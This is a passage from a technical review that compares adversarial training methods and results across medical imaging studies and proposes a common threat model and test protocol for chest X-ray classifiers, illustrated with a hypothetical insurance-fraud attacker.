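| AutoAttack | 738.6 s | 1,464.0 s |

AutoAttack took only 12 minutes on the retinal images, though that was about 33 times as long as PGD. On the skin images, it finished sooner than Square Attack alone, even though Square Attack is one of its four parts. This is presumably because AutoAttack runs Square Attack only on images that the earlier attacks failed to fool.

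For chest X-rays, Dong and colleagues switched to AUC. They took 10,000 images from ChestX-ray14, a public collection labelled for 14 diseases, and trained on 8,000. AUC is written here as a percentage, so 50 is random ranking:

| Training | Clean | PGD at 1/255 | PGD at 4/255 | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.0 | 23.3 | 14.0 | 11.7 |
| PGD at 8/255 | 71.4 | 67.1 | 53.1 | 35.5 |
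| PGD at 4/255 | 73.6 | 65.9 | 51.7 | 30.4 |

Under attack at 8/255, the adversarially trained network has an AUC of 35.5, which means it ranks healthy images above diseased ones more often than not. This is three times the undefended network's AUC under the same attack, but it is still below the 50 that a network would get by giving every image the same score.

The benchmark has no networks trained with FGSM and none trained under L2, so readers can use it to compare iterative methods with each other for one norm, but not with single-step training.

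### The same datasets in another laboratory

MPAdvT is the closest method to single-step training in the benchmark. For each batch, Xu and colleagues draw a radius from 0.01 to 0.04 and a step count from one to five, and they leave about half the batches unattacked. When they draw one step, the method is single-step training with a random start.

They compared it with standard PGD training on three tasks and attacked the defended networks only with four-step PGD at 4/255. They did not apply MAAdvT, their misclassification-aware method, to the chest X-rays.

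| Accuracy | Melanoma | Retinopathy | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, clean | 87.5% | 89.0% | 86.5% |
| Undefended, attacked | 0.0% | 0.0% | 45.0% |
| PGD training, attacked | 80.2% | 25.0% | 81.6% |
| MPAdvT, attacked | 82.4% | 31.1% | 83.9% |
| MAAdvT, attacked | 82.8% | 34.0% | not tested |

Dong and colleagues later tested MPAdvT on images from the same three sources, so this is one of the few medical results that a second laboratory has checked. The method's advantage over standard PGD training may have been real in the original setting, but it was much smaller or absent in theirs. At 4/255 under 20-step PGD, MPAdvT led by 3.0 points on four-grade retinopathy, where Xu and colleagues had found a lead of 6.1, and by 0.8 points on two-class skin images, where they had found 2.2. On chest X-rays it was 0.3 points behind in AUC, whereas Xu and colleagues had found it 2.3 points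 ahead in accuracy.

The absolute figures agree even less. Undefended classifiers performed differently on clean images even when the studies named the same dataset. For retinopathy, the classifier of Xu and colleagues was right on 89.0% of clean images, and that of Dong and colleagues on 50.0% with four grades or 71.3% with two. Xu and colleagues used a different network, Inception-v3, on images of 299 by 299 pixels. On the chest X-rays, their undefended network had a clean AUC of 0.807 and Dong's had 0.710, probably in part because Dong and colleagues trained on only 8,000 images.

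The 80.2% accuracy under attack for melanoma is far higher than any in Dong's benchmark, but Xu and colleagues do not report the clean accuracy of their defended networks. If 80.2% of the test lesions were benign, a network that called every lesion benign would get this score under any attack. Melanoma is the rarer diagnosis in most skin collections, so the share of benign lesions in the test set is worth checking.

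Xu and colleagues also measured how often the diagnosis flipped between one slightly altered copy of an image and the next, using ordinary changes such as blur, rotation and brightness. After MPAdvT, the flip rate fell from 9.5% to 0.0% for melanoma, from 12.4% to 0.0% for retinopathy and from 38.1% to 0.3% for chest X-rays. They take this as evidence of robustness. But a network that always gives the same answer also has a flip rate of zero, which makes the check more important. A table of clean sensitivity and specificity would have shown whether that was happening here.

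Their attack was also mild. It left an undefended VGG19, an older type of network, with 52.8% accuracy on melanoma, while Dong's undefended network kept 12.5% on two-class skin images at the same radius with 20 steps. Xu and colleagues do not report the radius or number of steps for their standard PGD training, so a reader cannot tell whether MPAdvT did better because it varied the radius or because standard training used an unsuitable one.

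The same attack can lower accuracy much more than AUC. Xu and colleagues trained a generator network to produce a perturbation for each image that would fool their chest X-ray classifier. Perturbations with an L-infinity size of 11, apparently in grey levels, cut accuracy on validation images from 86.5% to 39.5% but lowered AUC only from 0.807 to 0.748. They probably moved most scores in the same direction, across the decision threshold, without changing their order much.

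### What robustness costs on clean and corrupted images

Mouton and colleagues used TRADES with a ten-step PGD attack at 4/255 to train on five tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardised medical images, at 32 by 32 pixels. Their metric was balanced accuracy, which fell from 88.55% with ordinary training to 76.08% with TRADES on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images. On OCTMNIST, which contains cross-sectional scans of the retina, it fell from 82.90% to 72.60%.

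They explain the loss by nonrobust features, faint patterns that predict the diagnosis but that a small perturbation can switch. To test whether medical images contain such patterns, they perturbed each training image until a network gave a randomly chosen diagnosis, then relabelled the image with that diagnosis. To a specialist, the images would look unchanged but mislabelled. A new network trained on them still scored 59.24% on ordinary PathMNIST test images with their true labels, where guessing gives 11%. The same experiment on pneumonia images gave 81.62%. The faint patterns therefore carry diagnostic information, and a network that learns to ignore them loses some of that information.

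The same patterns are fragile when image quality changes. Mouton and colleagues tested their networks on copies of the test images with altered contrast, noise, blur or compression. Ordinary training averaged 24.89% on PathMNIST and 27.72% on OCTMNIST, while TRADES averaged 45.78% and 60.90%. Pneumonia was the only task in which adversarial training did not help. For a hospital whose scanners vary, this gain may matter more than resistance to an attacker, but it was measured on artificial corruptions. Mouton and colleagues also did not train any network specifically to withstand these corruptions, and they concede that doing so might narrow the gap. Using ten-step PGD increased the computation needed for their training about tenfold.

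*Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) found less benefit. The study trained classifiers on chest X-rays, mammograms and lung ultrasound, and judged them by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true outcome. On X-rays and ultrasound, networks trained with plain PGD remained sensitive to changes in contrast. Both findings may be right, because contrast was only one of several corruptions in Mouton's average, and a contrast change shifts whole regions of the image together, unlike the fine noise that PGD tends to produce. Unlike balanced accuracy, the Brier score also penalises correct predictions made with low confidence.

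The study's own method, RTDA, trains on PGD images and penalises disagreement between the network's outputs on clean, artificially altered and attacked copies. It was more robust than plain PGD training to changes in contrast. Under attack, it scored a few points below plain PGD training on X-rays at large radii, above it on mammograms at most radii, and below it on ultrasound.

The studies also differ in how much clean accuracy fell after adversarial training. Mouton and colleagues measured a 12-point drop on tissue images, but Martínez-Martínez and colleagues report no loss on X-rays or mammograms, and the X-ray networks of Dong and colleagues improved slightly. Dong and colleagues also cite Han and colleagues, who added a second set of batch normalization layers to adversarial training and gained robustness without losing clean accuracy. Part of the difference must come from the radius.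 When Dong and colleagues halved the training radius for X-rays, clean AUC rose from 71.4 to 73.6. A claim that robustness doesn't reduce clean accuracy therefore needs to include the radius, in a unit the reader can interpret.

### Radii of 2, 0.15 and 0.3

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues trained with a radius of 2 on X-rays, 0.15 on mammograms and 0.3 on ultrasound. They don't state the norm or the pixel scale for these experiments. The table converts each radius to grey levels out of 255 under three possible interpretations. The last row assumes one channel and an evenly spread perturbation.

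| Reading | X-rays, 225 × 225 | Mammograms, 1024 × 1024 | Ultrasound, 255 × 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, pixels from 0 to 255 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| L-infinity, pixels from 0 to 1 | 510 | 38 | 77 |
| L2, pixels from 0 to 1 | 2.3 | 0.04 | 0.3 |

The middle reading is impossible for X-rays, since a change of 510 levels is twice the whole range from black to white. The undefended mammogram classifier stayed above 50% accuracy until the radius reached 5. That would be surprising if the radius were five grey levels in L-infinity, because half a grey level was enough to defeat the undefended classifiers of Ma and colleagues. An L2 radius of 5 on a scale from 0 to 1 would be an average change of 1.2 grey levels. The paper's general description of adversarial training also gives L2 as the common choice. L2 on a scale from 0 to 1 is therefore the likeliest reading, but the paper should have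 stated the norm and scale.

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues suggest that mammograms are harder to attack because of their high resolution. If the norm is L2, a simpler explanation may be that a fixed radius is spread over 21 times as many pixels in a mammogram as in one of their X-rays, which makes the change much fainter.

They chose the X-ray and ultrasound radii by finding where the undefended network began to fail. This guarantees the attack has some effect, but it bases the radius on one network's weakness rather than on what an attacker could do. For mammograms they followed an earlier oncology study that had used a small radius. That study divided its pixel values by their standard deviation, so the same radius would allow a different amount of change to the mammograms unless they were scaled the same way.

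Both clean and robust accuracy on the ultrasound data may be too high. The dataset has 3,119 frames from 195 videos, split 80 to 20 between training and testing, and the paper does not say whether all frames from a video stayed on the same side. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so if the frames were split at random, the networks were trained on close copies of the test images.

### Training and testing with FGSM alone

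In *Towards More Robust and Scalable Deep Learning Systems for Medical Image Analysis*, Yenumala, Zhang and Lo used single-step training on four MedMNIST tasks. They fine-tuned three pre-trained networks for five epochs, then trained them further on FGSM images with a radius of 0.001. They tested with FGSM at radii from 0.001 to 0.005. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the training radius is a quarter of a grey level and the largest test radius is 1.3 grey levels.

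Adversarial training helped in every case at the largest radius. On pneumonia X-rays, for example, it raised DenseNet121's accuracy at a radius of 0.005 from 54.01% to 64.10%. But the study used only FGSM attacks, so it cannot show whether any of the networks had suffered catastrophic overfitting.

In one of them, on breast ultrasound, the adversarially trained MobileNetV2 scored 71.79% on clean images and between 73.08% and 75.00% on attacked ones. The attacks failed, since they raised accuracy. Catastrophic overfitting could explain this, because it can push accuracy on single-step attacks above clean accuracy. Evaluating the network with PGD would test that explanation. The network may instead be labelling almost every image as not cancer, which measuring its sensitivity would test. In the training set, 399 of 546 images (73.1%) are normal or benign, so if the test set has similar shares,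 a network that never reports cancer would score about as well.

The excluded result from the same dataset supports the same conclusion. ResNet50 reached only 25% accuracy on breast ultrasound, which Yenumala and colleagues blamed on overfitting to a small training set. Overfitting alone would not usually push a two-class model so far below 50%, whereas a network that called nearly every image malignant would score about 27%.

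Yenumala and colleagues also tried knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to copy the output probabilities of a larger one. On OCTMNIST, the distilled network's accuracy fell only from 78.69% to 77.13% at the largest radius, while the adversarially trained DenseNet121 fell from 75.29% to 58.07%. They conclude that distillation suits large datasets better. Gradient masking would produce the same small drop, and Square Attack would have been a useful check for it.

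Limited hardware may explain many of these choices. Yenumala and colleagues worked on a computer with a Core i7 processor and integrated graphics, and could not adversarially train ResNet50 on OCTMNIST. Researchers with little computing power have the most reason to choose single-step training, and also to train briefly and test with an attack that needs little computation. A reader who groups published results by training method may therefore be comparing how much computing power the researchers had.

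### The settings side by side

The table adds the skin-lesion study of Li and colleagues, whose method gives each image its own radius.

| Study | Images and size | Networks | Training attack | Test attack | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Retina, skin, chest X-ray; size not stated | ResNet-18, Wide-ResNet-28-10, MobileNetV2 | PGD, L-infinity, mostly 8/255 | FGSM, 20-step PGD, AutoAttack and others, L-infinity, 1/255 to 8/255 | Accuracy; AUC for X-rays |
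| Xu and colleagues | Skin 224, retina 299, chest X-ray 224 | Attention network, Inception-v3, CheXNet | PGD, radius and steps not stated; MPAdvT, L-infinity, 0.01 to 0.04, 1 to 5 steps | 4-step PGD, L-infinity, 4/255 | Accuracy |
| Mouton and colleagues | Five MedMNIST tasks, 32 | Wide-ResNet-16-8 | TRADES, 10-step PGD, L-infinity, 4/255 | AutoAttack, L-infinity, 4/255 | Balanced accuracy |
| Martínez-Martínez and colleagues | Chest X-ray 225, mammogram 1024, ultrasound 255 | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | 7-step PGD, radius 2, 0.15 or 0.3, norm and scale not stated | 20-step PGD, range of radii, norm and scale not stated | Accuracy; Brier score |
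| Yenumala and colleagues | Four MedMNIST tasks, 32 | DenseNet121, MobileNetV2, ResNet50 | FGSM, L-infinity, 0.001 on a 0-to-1 scale | FGSM, L-infinity, 0.001 to 0.005 | Accuracy |
| Li and colleagues | Skin; size not stated | Three larger, three lightweight | 7-step PGD, L2, 0.3, scale not stated | 20-step PGD under L2, 20-step I-FGSM under L-infinity | Accuracy |

No two rows match on all three of test attack, radius and measure. The only study that relies on FGSM training also has the smallest stated L-infinity training radius, about 1/16 of Mouton's and 1/31 of Dong's. If its networks fail at 4/255, the cause could be the single-step training or the small training radius.

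Image size affects the results even when studies use the same norm and unit. By the square-root rule for L-infinity attacks, enlarging an image from 32 to 224 pixels a side gives the attacker about seven times the first-order gain at the same radius. This may be why Yenumala's undefended ResNet50 still classified 70.83% of pneumonia images correctly at 1.3 grey levels, while Ma and colleagues defeated a ResNet-50 on larger chest X-rays with half a grey level. Yenumala and colleagues credit the network's design for this accuracy, but Ma and colleagues used the same design.

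### One FGSM result and one PGD result on a common scale

The Yenumala and Mouton studies are the most likely to be comparable, because both include PneumoniaMNIST at 32 by 32 pixels with the standard split. Yenumala's FGSM-trained ResNet50 kept 74.84% accuracy at its largest test radius, and Mouton's TRADES network kept 73.85%. Taken at face value, these results suggest that single-step training did as well as ten-step training with a fraction of the computation.

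The two studies used slightly different images. Yenumala and colleagues enlarged theirs from 28 by 28 pixels, while Mouton and colleagues shrank theirs from 64 by 64, so Mouton's images may hold finer detail. No calculation on the published accuracies can correct for this difference.

Converting the radius units does not make Yenumala's results comparable with Mouton's, because Yenumala did not test at Mouton's radius of 4/255. Yenumala's 0.005 equals 1.3/255, about a third of Mouton's radius. Between 0.001 and 0.005, the FGSM-trained network's accuracy fell by about two percentage points for each 0.001 increase in radius. Extending that trend to 4/255 gives an accuracy of about 53%, but there is no reason to expect the trend to stay linear. Dong's undefended network shows that accuracy under FGSM can even rise with the radius.

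Converting an FGSM accuracy to an AutoAttack accuracy also requires knowing how much further AutoAttack lowers it. In Dong's two-class retinal results at 1/255, the further drop is 34 points for the undefended network and zero for the PGD-trained one. The drop for an FGSM-trained network could fall anywhere in that range or beyond it, depending on whether the network had collapsed. Estimating it for Yenumala's network would require running at least one iterative attack on that network.

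The studies also use different measures. Mouton and colleagues report balanced accuracy, while Yenumala and colleagues report plain accuracy. If five in eight test images show pneumonia, a plain accuracy of 74.84% could correspond to a balanced accuracy anywhere from 66% to 80%, depending on how the errors divide between images with and without pneumonia. Converting one measure to the other would require the sensitivity and specificity under attack, which are missing.

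Even with all of this supplied, the networks would still differ. Yenumala's ResNet50 was pre-trained, then fine-tuned normally for five epochs before adversarial training. Mouton and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet from scratch and searched for good settings. In Dong's benchmark, changing only the network changed the robust accuracy of PGD training by 17 points. The training radii also differ by a factor of sixteen. Only new training runs could separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the method.

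The studies' gains over an undefended network are not comparable either. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 4 points in Yenumala's study, from 70.83% to 74.84%, and by about 74 points in Mouton's, where AutoAttack reduced the undefended network's accuracy to almost zero. Most of that difference reflects how hard each test was on the undefended network.

Two results on the tissue images in PathMNIST are more comparable. SORA, the single-step method of Teymourian and colleagues, kept 35.54% accuracy, and Mouton's TRADES network kept 57.45% balanced accuracy. Both figures come from AutoAttack under L-infinity, but the attack radius was 8/255 for SORA and only 4/255 for TRADES.

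True robust accuracy cannot rise with the radius, so if AutoAttack's figures are close to the truth, SORA's accuracy at 4/255 lies between 35.54% and its clean accuracy of 84.88%. The TRADES figure of 57.45% falls well inside that range, so the range does not show which method is more accurate at 4/255, even before allowing for the difference in measure. The same reasoning places TRADES anywhere between 0% and 57.45% at 8/255. Mouton and colleagues trained networks at 8/255 but published only the clean results. Running AutoAttack on SORA's saved weights at 4/255 and scoring by balanced accuracy would put both results on the same test, though the networks and training radii would still differ.

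## Writing one threat model for all the methods compared

Two medical studies can disagree because they assume different attackers, or because one searches harder than the other for a successful attack. Further testing can correct for unequal effort but not for different attackers. A threat model defines a set $\Delta(x)$ of perturbations that the attacker may add to an image $x$. This set fixes the true robust accuracy of a classifier $f$ on $n$ test images:

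$$R=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\delta\in\Delta(x_i)}\mathbf 1\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the classifier gives the correct diagnosis $y_i$ and 0 otherwise, so an image counts only if no permitted perturbation changes the answer. Any real attack gives an upper bound on $R$. If two studies share $\Delta$, anyone with the saved weights can rerun the weaker attack with more steps, but if their sets $\Delta$ differ, the two figures estimate different quantities, however strong the attacks are.

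Before training, a developer should therefore write a threat model that describes the attacker and a separate test protocol that describes how they will train the networks and search for attacks.

### The form, filled in for a chest X-ray classifier

Suppose an insurer uses a classifier to confirm a pneumothorax on a chest X-ray before it pays a clinic for treatment. This adapts the billing fraud that Finlayson and colleagues imagined for skin clinics. The clinic sends 1,024 by 1,024 pixel files with 4,096 grey levels, and the insurer's software averages each 4 by 4 block of pixels to make a 256 by 256 network input. The smallest pneumothorax that matters covers 4,000 pixels of the file and differs from its surroundings by 160 grey levels. These values are invented.

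| Field | Why every method needs the same entry | Entry for this classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Altering training images is a different attack from altering test images | After training; the training images are genuine |
| Knowledge | Attackers who know less usually do less damage | Weights, image processing and decision threshold |
| Goal | Forcing one particular answer is harder than causing any error | Make the classifier report a pneumothorax |
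| Starting image | An attacker who can pick an easy image needs a smaller change | One genuine X-ray per claim, of the right patient, without pneumothorax |
| Point of entry | Later processing can weaken or remove the change | The stored file, before the insurer's software shrinks it |
| Permitted changes | The radius limits the attacker's power | L-infinity: 10, 20 or 40 grey levels. L2: 632, 1,265 or 2,530 grey levels |
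| Valid pixel values | Rounding and clipping can undo an attack | Whole numbers from 0 to 4,095, in one channel |
| Harmful errors | Two studies may count different mistakes | A reported pneumothorax where a panel of radiologists agreed there was none |

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, proposed several of these fields, including the starting image. They also asked which side moves first. Here the insurer moves first, because the attacker sees the finished network. If the attacker had to commit to a method first, the insurer could collect examples the method produced and train a network to recognise them.

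Where the attacker alters the image matters because software changes the image on its way to the network. A change made inside the scanner would have to survive any contrast enhancement the scanner applies before saving. A change to the stored file passes only through the insurer's averaging. A change at the network input avoids both steps and can use decimal values that the file cannot store. To attack the stored file, the developer puts the averaging step inside the model, rounds the altered pixels to whole numbers and checks the diagnosis again. Rounding can increase the L2 length of the perturbation, so the developer should recheck that too.

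The radii are based on the lesion's contrast and size. The upper limit under L-infinity is 80 grey levels, which is half the contrast of the smallest lesion, as with the CT inserts. The L2 limit is the length of a change of 80 levels in all 4,000 pixels of the pneumothorax, or $80\sqrt{4000}\approx 5{,}060$. The form uses radii of an eighth, a quarter and a half of each limit. The customary L-infinity radius of 8/255 would be 128 grey levels on this scale, well past the point where the task becomes impossible.

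The L-infinity and L2 balls each allow changes that the other excludes. At the largest radii, the L-infinity attacker can spread a change over the whole image that has 16 times the L2 norm allowed to the L2 attacker. The L2 attacker can change 100 pixels by 253 levels each, which is more than the contrast of the pneumothorax. A reader test should therefore include concentrated changes as well as faint noise.

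This form counts only false alarms as harm, so a classifier that never reported a pneumothorax would be rated perfectly robust even though it was useless. To rule this out, the developer sets each network's decision threshold so that it detects 90% of pneumothoraces on clean validation images. Attacks meant to make the classifier miss disease need a separate form, with starting images from patients who have the disease.

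### The test protocol and the experiment

The protocol covers everything else that could explain a difference between single-step and iterative training:

| Item | Entry for both methods |
|---|---|
| Attacks | PGD with 100 steps and ten random starts, the parts of AutoAttack that work with two classes, and perturbations transferred from a similar network |
| Data | No patient in more than one split; test images from hospitals that supplied no training images |
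| Test set | 900 patients without pneumothorax and 400 with it |
| Network | One architecture, with the same pre-training |
| Tuning | Six settings for each method and norm, compared on validation images under PGD |
| Compute | Backward passes and hours, including tuning |
| Seeds | Five, with a separate result for each |

The 95% interval is about ±3 points both for a specificity of 70% under attack, measured on 900 patients, and for a sensitivity of 90% on unattacked images, measured on 400 patients.

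The experiment trains both methods under both norms, as in the four-model design, and adds an ordinary network as a baseline. With five seeds each, these five kinds of training give 25 final networks, and six tuning runs for each kind add 30 more. Testing the final networks at three radii in each norm gives 150 robustness figures. The developer can save time by starting with the smallest radius, because a perturbation that succeeds at 10 grey levels is also allowed at 20 and 40. The larger attacks then need to run only on the images that are still classified correctly.

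Clean figures belong beside every robust one, and the last column should give the worst case for each image:

$$R_{\mathrm{both}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\big(r_i^{\infty},\,r_i^{2}\big)$$

Here $r_i^{\infty}$ is 1 if image $i$ withstands every L-infinity attack and 0 if it does not, and $r_i^{2}$ is the same for L2. This column can reverse a ranking, as in these invented results at a quarter of each limit:

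| Network | Clean sensitivity | Clean specificity | Specificity, L-infinity | Specificity, L2 | Specificity, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 90% | 92% | 70% | 72% | 55% |
| Iterative | 90% | 91% | 66% | 67% | 64% |

The single-step network is more accurate under each norm separately, but the two attacks fool it on different images, while they fool the iterative network on mostly the same ones. The iterative network is therefore the better choice for an insurer whose attackers may use either kind of change.

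The methods can fairly be compared at equal epochs or at equal compute, so the developer should report both comparisons. At equal compute, the developer can use the time saved by single-step training for a wider network or more tuning runs.

### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is the nearest thing to a shared standard for everyday photographs. It assumes a white-box attacker and fixes the radii in advance, at 8/255 under L-infinity and 0.5 under L2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and at 4/255 under L-infinity for ImageNet. Each norm has its own leaderboard, which lists clean accuracy next to robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues themselves rerun AutoAttack on the submitted models.

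They also exclude defences without useful gradients, defences that behave randomly and defences that run an optimisation while classifying, all of which need specially designed attacks. AutoAttack can miss failures even among permitted models, so its software prints a warning when the gradient-free Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks. The defence that scored 18.50% in Croce and Hein's evaluation had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. Its accuracy fell to 7.40% when Square Attack was run from 30 starting points instead of one.

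RobustBench ranks finished models, so readers cannot use it to rank training methods. Entrants choose their own network, training data and compute, and Croce and colleagues record these differences in notes. In 2021 the top two CIFAR-10 entries used a very large network and extra training images. If a single-step model scores lower than these, the number of attack steps may not be the main reason. The leaderboards also contain no medical images and no score for robustness to both norms, though Croce and colleagues list attacks under several norms as a possible extension.

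In their analysis, robust accuracy varied widely between classes, and some methods, including MART, produced larger differences than other methods with similar overall robustness. This is another reason to report sensitivity and specificity, because the least robust class in a medical classifier might be the disease.

RobustBench also has no baseline of ordinary networks, so *VanillaBench* (2026) adds one. The newest robust models come closer to the clean accuracy of ordinary networks than early ones did, but the gap is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

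### Chest X-rays and the risk of each error

Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed 16 papers on attacks against chest X-ray classifiers and found gaps in their test protocols. Each paper used only one X-ray dataset, nine tested a single architecture, nine reduced the task to two diagnoses, and only two tested a strong defence.

Their own experiments support keeping the data fixed. They attacked networks trained on different public collections, using test images from three of those collections (NIH, CheXpert and PadChest). Under attack, the network trained on NIH images had a top-1 accuracy of 13.78% on NIH, 34.38% on CheXpert and 3.31% on PadChest. The tenfold difference between CheXpert and PadChest is larger than most differences between training methods.

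They also show why a form must define harmful errors. Radiologists disagree about chest X-rays, and CheXpert has a separate label for uncertain findings. If readers disagree about the original image, nobody can be confident that an attack made the classifier wrong. Ghamizi and colleagues respond with measures such as top-3 accuracy. The form above instead scores only images the panel agreed on. This gives cleaner labels but leaves out borderline cases, which a fraudulent clinic would probably choose, so the developer should report those separately.

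They propose a score called RISK to measure how serious an error is. It adds up the network's outputs under attack for all findings, giving more weight to findings that rarely occur together with the network's original answer. Infiltration often occurs with atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) but rarely with pneumothorax, so confusing it with pneumothorax adds more to the score. None of the usual error measures correlated with RISK.

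However, rarity is a poor measure of harm. Missing a pneumothorax can be dangerous even if the network instead reports a finding that often accompanies it. The score also starts from the network's own answer on the clean image, which may already be wrong. A table of harms written by radiologists, with a weight for each pair of true and reported findings, would avoid both problems.

Ghamizi and colleagues did not test any adversarially trained networks, so we cannot use their results to compare FGSM training with PGD training. They limit the perturbation by a "p-norm" without saying which one, although their update follows the sign of the gradient, which suggests L-infinity. Their tables report accuracy under attack without clean accuracy, so a reader cannot tell how much of a low score comes from the attack.

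### An attacker inside one hospital

Federated learning lets several hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patients' images. In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker with white-box access at one hospital who cannot change how the server combines the hospitals' updates. They test models built on CLIP, a network that matches images to text, using tissue slides, CT images of organs and images of kidney cells.

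Their threat model is more explicit than most in medicine, but it leaves unclear whether the attack happens during or after training. They describe perturbations that spread into the shared model when the server combines updates, which would be an attack on training. But their FGSM and PGD formulas describe altering an image to fool a fixed network. They test planted backdoors separately.

The paper names both L2 and L-infinity as limits, but all its attacks use L-infinity, with radii of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05. It does not say whether the radius applies before or after pixel values are rescaled to between −1 and 1. A radius of 0.03 is 7.7 grey levels out of 255 if it applies before rescaling, and 3.8 if it applies after.

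Their attack budget shows why a protocol must state step sizes. At the middle radius of 0.03, the iterative attacks took ten steps of 0.001, so an attack that starts from the original image can change a pixel value by at most 0.01, a third of the radius, while FGSM uses all of it. On organ images, the model trained by averaging all the hospitals' weights kept 62.8% accuracy under this iterative attack and 56.3% under FGSM. The short steps are a simpler explanation for this gap than gradient masking.

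Fime and colleagues also tested a defence that perturbs each incoming image to counteract possible attacks. Against the weakest FGSM attack on organ images, it lowered the attack success rate of the same model from 24.3% to 21.3%. Accuracy under attack also fell, from 66.3% to 20.2%, although they conclude that the defence partly restores accuracy. If the success rate covers only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, the defended model's clean accuracy was about 26%, compared with 90% without the defence. Reporting clean accuracy beside each robust accuracy would have shown this drop.

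On kidney cells, the defended model scored exactly 32.07% under all four attacks at all three strengths. A network that gave every image the same label would produce this pattern. Fime and colleagues did not compare adversarial training, so their study contributes a plausible attacker but no evidence on FGSM or PGD training.

### What official guidance requires

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks on AI systems by type of system, stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A developer could take several of the form's headings from this list. The taxonomy is voluntary, and it does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application.

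The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before companies sell them. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a nonbinding draft. According to *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, FDA guidance includes model evasion, the kind of attack that adversarial training resists, among the risks specific to AI. The commentary also describes AAMI CR515:2025, an industry document that lists 15 types of threat to medical devices that use machine learning.

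The draft is more detailed about test data. FDA says test images should generally come from clinical sites that took no part in development, and developers should have no access to the images. Companies should process these images only as they would in actual use. FDA also asks how uncertain the reference diagnoses are and how much clinicians disagreed. A company that follows this advice will already have several entries for the form and the protocol.

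Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples among the threats that developers must address where appropriate, but doesn't specify a norm or radius. None of these three texts requires testing at a particular radius, so two developers could follow all of them and still report robustness figures that can't be compared.

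### Whether norm balls describe real attackers

Gilmer and colleagues argue that the standard test does not match real threats. They found well over fifty papers that assume the attacker receives a random image and may change it only within a small norm ball. They looked for a real system in which the attacker would need the altered image to be indistinguishable from the original, but found no convincing case.

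The insurance example has this weakness too. The insurer never sees the original X-ray, so the clinic doesn't need to keep the altered file close to it. The file only has to look like a real X-ray of the right patient, so the clinic could crop the image, tilt it or change its contrast. Gilmer and colleagues point out that for most images, even a one-pixel shift is a large change under any of the usual norms.

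Robustness inside the ball may also not carry over to such changes. Gilmer and colleagues tested the digit network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with PGD. Accuracy fell to 0% when an attacker could change the background pixels freely but had to leave the digit intact. They also drew a line across the image at a random angle, which requires no knowledge of the network, and typically needed six attempts to cause an error.

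An attacker may not need to alter any images. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits genuine images and waits for a mistake. Suppose the clinic can take three X-rays of a healthy patient and submit one that the classifier wrongly labels as diseased, if there is one. If the classifier has a clean specificity of 95% and its errors are independent, the clinic succeeds 14% of the time. If adversarial training lowers specificity to 90%, this rises to 27%. Errors on images of the same patient are not independent, so the true figures would be lower, but lower clean specificity still helps this attacker.

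Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with his colleagues on part of this. He argues that a developer should also consider how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error, and should weigh clean against robust accuracy by how often attacks will occur. Let $c_0$ and $r_0$ be the clean and robust accuracy of an ordinary network, and $c_1$ and $r_1$ those of an adversarially trained one. The second network gives more correct answers overall when the share of attacked images exceeds

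$$q^*=\frac{c_0-c_1}{(c_0-c_1)+(r_1-r_0)}$$

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce an example from earlier work in which one defended network became worthwhile when attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. A PGD-trained network in the same comparison was not the best choice at any attack frequency.

In the tissue results of Mouton and colleagues, TRADES lowered balanced accuracy on clean images by 12.47 points and raised balanced accuracy under attack by about 57.45 points. The break-even share of attacked images is therefore 12.47/(12.47 + 57.45), or about 18%. Few hospitals would expect that many attacks. However, the calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, and an insurer might lose far more from one successful fraud than from one mistaken refusal.

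The main reply to the objection is that norm balls make a repeatable minimum test. A small perturbation leaves the true diagnosis unchanged, so a computer can score millions of altered images without asking a radiologist. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge this advantage. They report that Goodfellow and his co-authors originally meant the norm ball as an easily evaluated toy problem, and that the best solutions to it have not generalised. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient.

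Whether a classifier needs to be robust inside the perturbation ball depends on the system. If attackers can edit files, a network that fails inside the ball is unsafe. But if the scanner signs each file digitally and the insurer checks the signature, the clinic cannot alter pixels. It can still choose which genuine images to submit, and in that case adversarial training might do more harm than good.

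FGSM and PGD training both try to minimise the worst loss inside the norm ball, so testing inside it is a suitable way to compare how well they do that. A claim about security needs further tests for changes that a clinic could make, such as small rotations, crops, contrast changes and a choice among several exposures. The developer can search a grid of these settings and report the worst result for each patient beside the norm-ball figures.

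### CT, pathology and photographs

The threat model could take the same form for all types of medical image, but its radius would need to vary. Fime and colleagues judged a perturbation imperceptible if the perturbed image's structural similarity to the original was at least 0.85. At a radius of 0.03, organ CT images scored 0.88 and tissue slides 0.86, but kidney cells scored only 0.82, even though the images in all three datasets had the same size and scaling.

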